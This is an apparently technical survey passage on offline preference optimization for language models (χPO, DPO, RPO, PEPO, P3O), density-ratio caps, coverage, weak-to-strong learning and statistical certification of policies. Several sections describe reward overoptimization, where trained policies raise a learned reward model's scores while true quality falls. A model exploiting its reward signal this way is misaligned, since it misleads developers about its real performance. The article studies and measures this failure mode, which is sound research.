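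The cap applies to the exact solution of the penalized problem. The theorem assumes that implied rewards are bounded, which gives a similar cap, with $V_{\max}$ in place of $R_{\max}$, for all policies in the class. The χPO loss includes only labelled responses, so a neural network trained with it could exceed this second cap unless the developer enforces the bound on implied rewards.

### How the cap loosens as data grow

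The cap rises as the dataset grows, because $\beta$ shrinks. The next table uses $\beta = 1/\sqrt{n}$. The theorem's $\beta$ has a larger constant, so the cap would be lower for the same number of comparisons.

| Comparisons | $\beta$ | Largest ratio | Limit on the beyond-human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 101 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 1,001 | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 10,001 | 1% |
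| 250 billion | 0.000002 | 500,001 | 50% |

Any fixed level can be reached with enough human comparisons, but collecting 250 billion of them is infeasible. A developer who tunes $\beta$ to the desired comparator needs far fewer. For the policy that gives beyond-human responses half the time, $C^\pi$ is 250,000, and the same simplification makes the tuned setting $1/\sqrt{250{,}000\,n}$. With a million comparisons, this is 0.000002, which is small enough to allow a one-half share of such responses.

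A million comparisons contain about two beyond-human responses on average, so the tuned cap stops binding at roughly the point where the data begin to include such responses. The guarantee is still weak at that point, with a gap of about 0.5, and reducing the gap to 0.05 takes 100 million comparisons.

A developer can use a $\beta$ of 0.000002 with only 10,000 comparisons. With the same simplified constants, the third term of the guarantee would be 50 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, so the theorem would prove nothing. But the policy could then give beyond-human responses half the time, and would do so if the reward model were right about them. The cap of 101 comes from the $\beta$ that the proof requires, not from the labels.

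A developer could also run χPO a second time with the trained policy as the new reference policy. The two caps multiply, so two rounds with $\beta = 0.01$ allow ratios of about 10,000. The theorem covers the second round only if that round's comparisons come from the new reference policy, so the developer would need to collect more labels.

### χPO in a summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same 1-billion-parameter Pythia language model, already fine-tuned to write summaries. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged how often the trained policies' summaries beat a baseline. An *epoch* is one pass through the training data, and the margins are standard errors over three training runs.

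| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

With the weak penalty, DPO collapsed but χPO did not. But the same $\beta$ is a stricter penalty in χPO than in DPO, and χPO's policy stayed much closer to the reference policy, so part of the difference comes from the stricter penalty. At the standard setting for DPO, a $\beta$ of 0.05 and one epoch, the two methods were about equal. With that $\beta$, χPO also lost quality after four epochs.

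The experiment supports the claim that χPO is robust but gives little evidence about the cap. Reducing $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the cap about tenfold, yet χPO's win rate fell after one epoch and after two. If the cap had been the main obstacle to better summaries, a higher cap should have helped.

### Adding a supervised loss

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) achieve pessimism in another way. In their theoretical algorithm, an imagined adversary picks a reward function that fits the labels well but gives the learner's policy a low reward. The policy must do well under that reward function, so it gains little from responses whose predicted reward is high but not supported by the labels. They show that under some conditions the problem reduces to minimizing the DPO loss plus a supervised loss, which trains the policy to imitate suitable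 responses, such as the preferred ones in the data. They call the practical method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

In a three-response example, $a$, $b$ and $c$ have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset is a single comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of $a$ and $b$. It is lowest when $b$ has a probability of zero, regardless of how the policy divides the rest between $a$ and $c$, so DPO can end up answering with $c$ half the time. RPO's supervised loss falls as the probability of $a$ rises, so RPO always answers with $a$.

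RPO would do the same if $c$ had a true reward of 2. When responses share no structure, the supervised loss has the same effect as a lower confidence bound, because both favour a labelled response over an unlabelled one regardless of the unlabelled one's true reward. In a language model, responses do share structure, so raising the probability of the preferred responses may also raise that of similar unlabelled ones.

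RPO sets no fixed limit on how far the supervised loss pulls the policy. Liu and colleagues consider only policies that give responses the reference policy could also give. Their method also keeps the KL form of the policy, so bounded rewards imply the loose cap of $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$.

RPO's theoretical algorithm provably competes with any policy that the data cover well. Huang and colleagues object that existing guarantees for the combined loss need the class of policies to be *convex*, which roughly means that a blend of two policies in the class must also belong to it. Language models with a fixed architecture don't satisfy this condition. Huang and colleagues prove, with their four-response problem as an example, that without convexity the combined loss can fail to compete with a well-covered policy. Their objection concerns the guarantee, and RPO may still produce a good policy when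 the guarantee doesn't hold.

### Guarantees against a penalized target

Some results seem to make pessimism unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that a policy based on plain reward estimates comes within $\epsilon$ of the best if the number of comparisons is at least

$$\frac{6}{\beta}\, e^{2/\beta + 1}\, C\, \frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon},$$

where rewards lie between 0 and 1, $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $C$ measures how well the data cover the reference policy. The proof uses the cap that the KL penalty imposes. Every candidate for the best penalized policy has density ratios between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$, so data that cover the reference policy also cover all the candidates to some degree.

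The formula for the number of comparisons needed includes the factor $e^{2/\beta}$, which grows quickly as $\beta$ shrinks. With $\beta = 1$, the part of the formula that depends on $\beta$ is about 120, and no response can become more than 2.7 times as likely. With $\beta = 0.2$, that part is about 1.8 million, and the cap rises to 148 times. Raising the probability of the beyond-human responses in the example to one half requires a $\beta$ of about 0.072, and the formula then gives more than 200 trillion comparisons. The guarantee is therefore useful only where the cap is tight. The paper's simulations use six possible responses and mainly test learning with new labels, not the offline case.

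The theorem compares the learned policy with the "best" policy, meaning the one that maximizes true reward minus the KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$, that policy gives beyond-human responses about 2.7 times in a million, so a learned policy can match it exactly and still almost never produce them.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of target in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. For the KL penalty, they combine pessimism with the curvature of the objective and need a number of observations proportional to $1/\epsilon$, whereas earlier guarantees under single-policy coverage needed $1/\epsilon^2$. The data have to cover only the best penalized policy, and a nearly matching lower bound shows that the required number of observations must grow with that policy's coverage coefficient.

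With more strongly curved penalties, including the χ² divergence, a learner provably needs neither pessimism nor any coverage condition. The number of observations it needs grows only with $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ and the size of the class of reward functions.

This result applies to the penalized objective, in which the χ² penalty already keeps the target close to the reference policy, so it does not show that thin data do no harm to true reward. In the one-in-a-million example with $\beta = 0.01$, the best penalized policy has a true value of about 0.0001, while a policy that gives only beyond-human responses has a value of 1. A learner can match the target exactly and still miss nearly all of the achievable reward. Readers of such a theorem therefore have to check whether $J$ includes the penalty.

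### Methods from 2026

χPO's theorem requires the labelled responses to come from the reference policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* removes this requirement with a method called PEPO, which combines DPO-style policies trained on separate parts of the data. For each response, it takes the lowest probability that any of these policies gives, after an adjustment that puts them on a common scale, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two policies give a response a probability of 0.3 and a third gives it 0.001, its weight before rescaling is 0.001. A rare response can become common only if every policy supports it.

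PEPO keeps a KL penalty and limits how far implied rewards can differ, which together cap density ratios at $e^{2R_{\max}/\beta}$. This is as loose as the ordinary KL cap, so the agreement requirement is usually the tighter restriction. The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the comparator and doesn't require knowing $C^\pi$ in advance. But it treats every prompt and response as unrelated, and the bound grows with the number of possible responses, so the guarantee is useless for language. The paper describes a guarantee for general policy classes with an unknown data distribution as its most important open problem.

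In its experiments, the comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses by many different models, so χPO's guarantee did not apply. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, the methods had the following win rates against the starting model, each at its best epoch:

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
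| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These runs used an approximation that combines the policies one token at a time, while the theorem covers a slower procedure that samples whole responses. Dividing the data into too many parts reduced quality because each policy had fewer comparisons to learn from.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, put pessimism into the reward and leave the KL penalty as it is. They assume that the reward model gives a distribution of possible rewards for each response. If this distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, training uses the reward

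$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The formula follows from letting an adversary lower the reward, with a penalty for departing from the model's distribution. For other distributions, the same argument gives $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, which approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the lowest possible reward as $\beta$ approaches zero. Two common practices, averaging the scores of several reward models and taking the lowest score, are therefore the extreme cases of this rule.

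In this method, a smaller $\beta$ weakens the pull of the reference policy but increases the deduction for uncertainty. Suppose a response has a mean reward of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while the alternatives have a known reward of 0.7. With $\beta = 0.05$, the response's adjusted reward is 0.8 and training favours it. With $\beta = 0.01$, its adjusted reward is 0.4 and training almost eliminates it. Hahami and colleagues note that separate parameters could fill the two roles of $\beta$. They also show that the normal formula can be too pessimistic when $\beta$ is small, giving an adjusted reward below the score from every reward model in the group.

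The method therefore restricts responses with uncertain rewards much more than rare responses. If the standard deviation were 0.01, the adjusted reward with $\beta = 0.01$ would be 0.895, and the policy would raise the probability of such responses from one in a million to about 99.7%. This could happen even if nobody had labelled them, as long as the reward model's confidence had another basis, such as features they share with labelled responses. That confidence has to be justified, because reward models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, and the standard deviation is then small even though the reward is wrong. Hahami and colleagues say the method requires calibrated uncertainty, and they have not yet trained any policies with the method.

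## Checking whether trained policies outdo their data

The theorems don't settle how good a trained policy is, so measuring that takes experiments. Many experiments report that a trained policy outperformed its data. How much such a result shows depends on what the policy was compared with, who judged the comparison and whether the training was pessimistic.

### Naming the rival and estimating its value

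Whether a trained policy outdoes its data depends on whether it is compared with the average data source, the best single source or the best policy that the data cover. In the example with two writers, each writer was worth 0.6 and the best covered policy was worth 0.9. A trained policy worth 0.8 would beat both writers and still be compatible with a ceiling at 0.9.

If the data cover the trained policy, the best covered policy must be at least as good, so a high score shows only that the best covered policy was better than it looked. To refute the claim that a trained policy can't outdo the best covered policy, researchers have to set a limit for what counts as covered, such as a maximum density ratio of 100, and then show that the trained policy beats every policy within that limit.

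Beating the reference policy doesn't show this. Suppose the judge always picks the response with the higher true reward, and there are no ties. The best policy with a density ratio of at most $C$ gives only the best $1/C$ of the reference policy's responses, and its win rate over the reference policy is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2C}.$$

This win rate is 90% if $C$ is 5 and 99.5% if $C$ is 100. A policy can therefore win 90% of comparisons by giving only the best fifth of the reference policy's responses. If $C$ is 100, even a policy whose responses were all better than the reference policy's would raise the win rate by only half a percentage point.

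A stronger rival makes the test more sensitive. Researchers can draw 100 responses to each prompt from the reference policy and have an accurate judge pick the best one. A response better than a share $u$ of the reference policy's responses beats this rival with probability $u^{100}$. A policy with a density ratio of at most 100 can therefore win at most 63% of the time, the average of this probability over the top 1% of the reference policy's responses. A clearly higher win rate would show that the trained policy is better than any such policy. But if the judge picks badly, the rival is too weak and the trained policy looks better than it is.

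The test measures coverage by density ratios alone, so it can miss better policies that the data cover through shared features.

Refuting the claim that pessimism puts a ceiling on a policy's performance requires a pessimistically trained policy that exceeds that ceiling. If a policy trained another way exceeds it, that still shows that the data don't impose the ceiling.

### Choosing an independent judge

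The judge must not be the reward model used in training, because training raises that model's scores whether or not the responses improve. *G3PO* (2026) describes an experiment that used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, to train a policy on mathematics problems. The reward was the sum of a check of the final answer and a learned reward model's score. When the researchers trained for three times the standard length, the average reward-model score rose from 0.65 to 0.91, but accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points and responses became 2.4 times as long.

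The paper's own method uses the reward model only to rank responses that are equally correct. With this method, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and accuracy fell by 0.5 points, so the problem was smaller but still there.

### A pessimistic method tested against the reference policy

In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) tested pessimistic training on two language tasks. Their method, P3O, starts from a fitted preference model, which predicts which of two responses people would prefer. The policy learns to win comparisons against an opponent, while an adversary like the one in RPO's theoretical algorithm adjusts the preference model to make the policy lose. A penalty keeps the adjusted model close to the fitted one on responses like those in the data. PRPO is a simpler version that assumes the preferences come from a single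 reward function.

The choice of opponent matters in theory. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, response $y_1$ always beats $y_2$, and the data contain no comparisons with $y_3$. If the opponent can answer with $y_3$, the worst case is that $y_3$ always beats $y_1$, so the pessimistic policy answers with $y_3$ half the time. They avoid this by restricting the opponent to covered policies, and the learned policy then always answers with $y_1$.

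They prove that, with this restriction, the learned policy's win rate against every covered policy is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - 2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}.$$

Here $C$ is the amount of coverage required, and $\varepsilon$ limits how much the preference models that fit the data can disagree about pairs of responses like those in the data. If $C$ is 4 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0025, the learned policy wins at least 30% of comparisons. Like the guarantees for rewards, this is a minimum, so the policy may win far more often. The guarantee doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' impossibility result for general preferences, because that result also includes rivals that the data don't cover.

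The language-model experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't cover. For summarizing Reddit posts, the policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, which had first learned to imitate human-written summaries. For the assistant task, it was a PaLM model with 8 billion parameters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the trained policies' responses against those of the reference policy, and saw each pair in both orders. The rival methods were:

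- DPO;
- REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that maximizes the learned reward;
- Nash-EMA, which uses a preference model and trains the policy against an average of its earlier versions, without pessimism.

On summarization, both pessimistic methods had higher win rates over the reference policy than all three competing methods. On the assistant task, Nash-EMA did about as well as the pessimistic methods. The paper plots these win rates but doesn't give the numbers.

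Longer training made the differences clearer. Gupta and colleagues trained for up to 20,000 steps on summarization and plotted 10,000 for the assistant. DPO became much worse, while P3O and PRPO didn't. On summarization, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA levelled off below the pessimistic methods, whose lead was larger when the comparison used each policy's final version instead of its best. REINFORCE scored higher than the pessimistic methods on the learned reward or preference model but lower with Gemini as the judge, which again shows why the judge must be independent.

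An independent judge's instructions can still favour some methods over others. The instructions for summarization described Gemini as a rater who prefers "very short and high quality summaries", and the pessimistic methods wrote shorter summaries than the other methods, so part of their lead may come from the instructions. On the assistant task, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA wrote responses 40% to 50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO, and REINFORCE turned nearly all its responses into lists. When Gupta and colleagues told Gemini to prefer responses that were not too wordy, the pessimistic methods did much better against both. The researchers also used Gemini to choose each method's settings, which may have inflated all the win rates somewhat.

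The experiment is good evidence that pessimism protects against overoptimization, as χPO's summarization experiment also suggested. It doesn't test for a ceiling on policy quality, because Gupta and colleagues compared the trained policies with the reference policy, not with the best of many reference responses or the human summaries that the reference policy imitates. It is also unclear whether the data cover the trained policies. According to the main text, the pessimistic policies moved further from the reference policy on summarization than REINFORCE did, but according to a figure caption, REINFORCE moved further.

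Distance from the reference policy wouldn't settle the matter anyway. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that training on a pessimistic reward, without a KL penalty, produced good policies far from the reference policy. It concludes that a KL penalty can be too pessimistic because it excludes such policies. P3O hardly restricts distance either, since its KL penalty has a $\beta$ of 0.00001, whereas DPO did best on summarization with a $\beta$ of 1.

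### Joining parts of several attempts

Offline reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps offers clearer cases of a policy outperforming its data. Suppose attempt P earns 5 in its first half and 1 in its second, while attempt Q earns 1 and then 5. Both pass through the same situation in the middle. A policy that follows P to the middle and Q from there earns 10, although no attempt in the data earned more than 6. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this *trajectory stitching*. Methods that estimate the value of each situation can do it because they pass the value of Q's second half back to the middle, which P also reaches.

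In a recent test, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, trained policies to schedule factory jobs on machines. They generated training schedules with simple dispatching rules, with a genetic algorithm that improves schedules over many rounds, and by random choice. Their learner uses a pessimistic penalty that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. They measured how much longer each schedule took than the best known one:

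| Source of the training data | Best result from the source | One schedule from the learned policy | Best of 100 from the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 14.13% | 12.34% | 6.57% |
| Genetic algorithm | 6.74% | 13.06% | 6.43% |
| Rules and genetic algorithm | 6.74% | 11.31% | 5.87% |
| Random choices | 28.16% | 10.68% | 5.86% |

The policy trained on random schedules gave the best results. A single schedule from it scored 10.68%, far better than the 28.16% reported for the random schedules themselves (lower is better). But the 28.16% probably understates how well random scheduling can do. A policy that merely imitated the random schedules reached 13.15% when it kept the best of 100 attempts, so the best of 100 random schedules would probably score about the same. The learned policy's single schedule is still better than that.

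When the policy was trained on data from the genetic algorithm, a single schedule it produced was almost twice as far from the best known time as the algorithm's best result. The policy beat the algorithm only when it could make 100 schedules and keep the shortest, and then by less than the variation between training runs. Picking the shortest schedule is easy because anyone can calculate exactly how long a schedule takes, but many language tasks have no exact way to score an answer.

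The researchers attribute the success of random data to its coverage, which included 7.7 times as many different combinations of situation and action as the data from dispatching rules. Across their datasets, those with more such combinations tended to produce better policies, while the average quality of the training schedules made no significant difference. Pessimism contributed little, as removing the penalty widened the gap to the best known schedule by less than 5% of its size.

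These results show that a policy trained with a pessimistic method can outperform the best complete attempt in its data, but not that it can outperform the best covered policy. Random choice can produce any possible schedule, including the best one, so in this sense the data cover a policy with a gap of zero.

Joining attempts also depends on complete attempts and informative rewards. In a smaller version of the experiment with random data, a single schedule had a gap of 11.61%. The gap was 39.11% when each training attempt had a 10% chance of ending early at each step, 20.48% when every delay counted the same, whatever its length, and 13.74% when the learner received its reward only at the end. Human comparisons of whole responses most resemble this last case, but they contain less information than an exact final score.

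According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, methods that learn to continue whole sequences from the data may not reliably produce combinations that the data doesn't contain. In a simulated maze in *QHyer* (2026), such a method stopped midway, while IQL, which estimates values, joined segments from different sources and reached the goal. But IQL never beat the genetic algorithm in the scheduling experiments. In the older benchmark *NeoRL* (2021), most offline algorithms failed to beat either plain imitation or the policy that had collected the data. The one exception was conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method.

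### Learning from weaker supervisors

A trained model can also beat the model that labelled its data. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, Burns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model at the level of GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. The stronger model outperformed its supervisor and recovered a substantial part of the gap between them. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual measure:

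$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 72 and the strong ceiling 80, the student has recovered 60% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. The "strong ceiling" is the score of the same strong model after training on correct labels. The formula allows a student to score above this baseline.

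A student can outdo its teacher because it doesn't have to copy all of the teacher's mistakes. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one to learn from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student is more likely to beat its teacher when its predictions approximate an average over possible teachers, in which individual errors partly cancel.

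The labels may cover the better policy in such cases. If a supervisor has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, a policy that is always right has a density ratio of only 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4. If the supervisor always gets certain questions wrong, the ratio for those questions is infinite. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes failures of this kind, in which the strong model becomes confidently wrong where the supervisor has blind spots.

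Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, test the idea in a setting closer to RLHF. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, on pairs of responses from two smaller models, always treating the larger one's response as the better. This matched GPT-4o's judgement in 80.5% of pairs. They used DPO, which is not pessimistic. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 57.2.

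| Source of preferred responses | Its score | Source of rejected responses | Its score | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 57.5 | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 55.5 | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 45.8 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 34.3 | 59.3 |

In every row, the trained model beat both sources and its own starting point. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models, gave a score of 63.0.

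The best result is less impressive against a stronger baseline. If we take the higher of the starting model's and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores on each benchmark, the average is 63.1, almost the same as the trained model's 63.4. The trained model did much better than both on AlpacaEval 2, scoring 36.1 against 17.8 for the better of the two. On the MATH benchmark it scored 42.6, well below the Qwen model's 63.1.

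The result therefore shows that a trained policy can outscore the best single source of its data, but not that it can outscore the best policy the data covers. A policy that picked the better of the two Qwen responses to each prompt could score well above 57.5 if the smaller model is often right where the larger one is wrong.

In a simpler experiment in the same paper, the trained model clearly outdid the labelled responses. Responses with more bold headings counted as better. The starting model wrote 5.9 headings on average. After DPO training on pairs in which a response with three headings beat one with two, it averaged 81.1. Training the starting model to imitate the three-heading responses instead reduced the average to 4.4.

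No labelled response in those pairs had more than three headings, so the density ratio relative to the data is infinite. On this measure, the data don't limit the policy to the level of the best labelled response. Pessimism wouldn't necessarily do so either, since a pessimistic learner that assumes a linear reward can also choose unlabelled responses.

But the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading, which a human reader would call overoptimization. The judge in this experiment only counted headings, which the labels also rewarded.

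Geng and colleagues attribute the gains to the difference between the two sources. If both make the same mistake, training the student towards one source's answers and away from the other's cancels that mistake, leaving what the preferred source does better. They prove for a simple classifier that this can improve a student already better than both sources. The proof requires that the difference between the sources' errors doesn't strengthen the student's own errors too much, and that training stops before the student learns the sources' errors.

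The method can also fail with better data. When Geng and colleagues took preferred responses from a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and rejected ones from models with 32 or 14 billion, training made Tülu worse. They suspect that training made good responses less likely, because even the rejected ones were much better than Tülu's own.

### Outperforming the experts a model imitates

Even plain imitation can produce a policy better than its demonstrators. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They attribute this to *low-temperature sampling*, which makes a model choose its most probable moves more often. Suppose each player finds the best move in a position 60% of the time and makes each of four mistakes 10% of the time. A model that imitates the players exactly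 has the same success rate, but if it always plays its most probable move, it finds the best move every time.

The data cover this better policy well, with a density ratio of 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. The training is not pessimistic, and the result refutes only the claim that a trained policy cannot outdo the best single player in its data.

Choosing the most probable action doesn't always help. When a policy imitates many rules, some of them bad, their most common choice may not be good. In van Remmerden and colleagues' scheduling experiments, a policy that imitated 16 combinations of dispatching rules and always took its most probable action had a gap of 29.13%, about twice the 14.13% of the best result from those rules.

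*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform its sources, and studies them with simulated experts who know different parts of a network of facts. In *skill denoising*, the model averages out the experts' mistakes, as in the chess example. In *skill selection*, it relies on whichever expert is best for the prompt, like the policy that uses the better of two writers. Both can work with responses already in the data. In *skill generalization*, the model combines what different experts know to answer questions that none of them could answer. The density ratio may then be infinite, and coverage has to come from structure the new answers share with the experts' answers.

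## Certifying a policy with new comparisons

A certification limit depends on the dataset and assumptions used, so a developer can raise it by collecting new labels on the policy's own responses.

### Why the old data can't settle the question

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) examines what happens when someone evaluates a new policy from an old policy's records. The usual estimator multiplies each recorded reward by the density ratio between the two policies. Responses that the old policy never gives contribute nothing to the estimate, so its average error is exactly the reward the new policy gets from them.

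In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy gives unrecorded responses 60% of the time, each worth −1, the estimator leaves out this −0.6 and values the bad policy at −0.1, the same as the good one. They prove that this mistake can persist even with infinite data from the old policy.

"Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support" considers three ways to handle responses that are missing from the data. A developer can ban them, predict their rewards from similar responses, or limit how often the policy gives them. A ban makes the estimate of the policy's reward unbiased, but it limits how good the policy can be, because it excludes the best response if that response is missing, even when the data contain many similar ones. Prediction avoids this limit, but any error in the predicted rewards carries over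 into the estimate.

Evaluating a policy with old data can take many records, even when the data cover the policy. In Jiang and Xie's analysis, the error for single-step tasks grows with the square root of the largest density ratio, so a ratio of 100 requires about 100 times as many records as a ratio of 1 for the same error. A policy's density ratio relative to itself is always 1, so a fresh sample of its responses covers it perfectly, however far it has moved from its training data.

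### Testing a fixed policy

A developer can certify a policy in five steps:

1. Freeze the policy, including its sampling settings, and choose the rival, the number of comparisons $n$ and the accepted chance of error $\delta$.
2. Draw $n$ new prompts at random from the distribution on which people will use the policy.
3. Sample one response to each prompt from the policy and one from the rival.
4. Show each pair to a labeller in random order, without revealing which response is whose.
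5. Count the wins, with a tie as half a win, and compute a lower bound on the true win rate.

Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value, supplies the bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true win rate} \;\ge\; \text{observed win rate} - \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.039, so an observed win rate of 0.62 proves a true win rate of at least 0.581. Without ties, an exact binomial calculation raises the lower bound to about 0.594.

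The formula contains no coverage coefficient and no measure of the size of the policy class. A pessimistic learner needs lower bounds that hold for every policy it might choose. This test needs a bound for only one policy, which the developer fixed before collecting the labels, so the formula applies whether or not training was pessimistic.

However, a policy can win most comparisons against a rival and still have a lower value. Suppose its reward is 1 higher than the rival's on 90% of prompts and 10 lower on the rest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it wins about 66% of comparisons, although its value is 0.1 lower. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy with a lower value can't win 66% of comparisons. In that case, a win rate of at least 0.581 implies that the policy's value is at least 0.32 higher than the rival's.

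For rare failures, an exact calculation gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. If a policy fails on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance of no failures in 1,000 independent trials is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. With Hoeffding's inequality, the developer could show only that it is below 3.9%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

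### Using an AI judge for most of the labels

An AI judge can label far more responses than people can, but a developer who treats its labels as correct loses the guarantee. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the judge's mistakes by using a small set of human labels to estimate how often the judge flags real failures and how often it flags good responses.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a policy fails less than 25% of the time, using a judge that flags 90% of failures and 10% of good responses. If a policy failed exactly 25% of the time, the judge would flag 30% of its responses. To pass, the policy must have a flagged share below 30%, by a margin that allows for chance in the verdicts and uncertainty about the judge's two error rates.

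With 10,000 judge labels and 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, their formula sets the threshold at about 25%. A policy with a true failure rate of about 19% would land on that threshold. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, a policy at the threshold would have a true failure rate of 24%. Nearly all of the margin comes from having only 100 human labels, and more judge labels would hardly reduce it. A test with the human labels alone would require an observed failure rate of about 18%, so this judge helps only slightly.

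*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) presents this as a choice between spending a human review budget on checking responses directly and spending it on measuring the judge's errors.

### What undoes a certificate

A certified lower bound on a policy's win rate may not hold if the mix of prompts changes. Suppose a policy wins 65% of comparisons on ordinary prompts and 35% on difficult ones. If a tenth of the prompts are difficult, its win rate is 62%. If users later send difficult prompts half the time, the win rate falls to 50%, below the certified 58.1%, although the policy hasn't changed.

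Repeated testing makes a false pass more likely. If a developer tests 20 versions that are all exactly as good as the rival, each on its own sample and with a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this problem on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, where some companies could test many models privately and publish only the best score. In its simulations, choosing the best of ten variants added about 100 points to the top score.

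The developer can correct for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of versions. With 20 versions and an observed win rate of 0.62, they can still prove a true win rate of at least 0.565. Alternatively, the developer can use one set of comparisons to pick a version and another to certify it.

Collecting comparisons until the result looks good is also a mistake. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) explains that a fixed-sample guarantee holds only if results are checked once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Developers who want to check results as they arrive need wider, "anytime-valid" bounds.

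Reusing one test set to guide a series of decisions has a similar effect, because the decisions gradually adapt to its quirks. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a remedy in which analysts access the test set only through an algorithm that limits what they can learn from it.

Another round of training produces a different policy, which needs its own certificate. The developer can train on the comparisons from the old test, but they are then offline data for the new policy and may not cover the responses it produces.

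### Training in rounds

New comparisons can improve a policy as well as test it. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse *on-policy DPO* in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Each round samples pairs of responses from the current policy, obtains labels for them and runs DPO on the labelled pairs. The penalty is always measured against the original reference policy.

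Their main theorems cover *linear softmax policies*, which have the form

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)\, e^{\theta^\top \phi(x,a)},$$

where $\phi$ gives $d$ known features and the weights $\theta$ have a length of at most $R$. The target is the policy that maximizes true reward minus the KL penalty, and the error is the distance between the learned weights and the target's. A policy can therefore reach the target and still be worse than the best possible policy, as with other guarantees against a penalized objective.

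The coverage coefficient $C$ compares how much the features vary under the target policy with how much they vary under the sampling policy, which supplies the responses. It is the largest ratio of the first to the second, over all feature directions and all sampling policies within distance $R$ of the target.

For a learner confined to $n$ pairs from the reference policy, Kim and colleagues prove a minimax lower bound. Whatever the method, its average error on some target is at least a constant times

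$$\sqrt{\frac{dC}{n}}.$$

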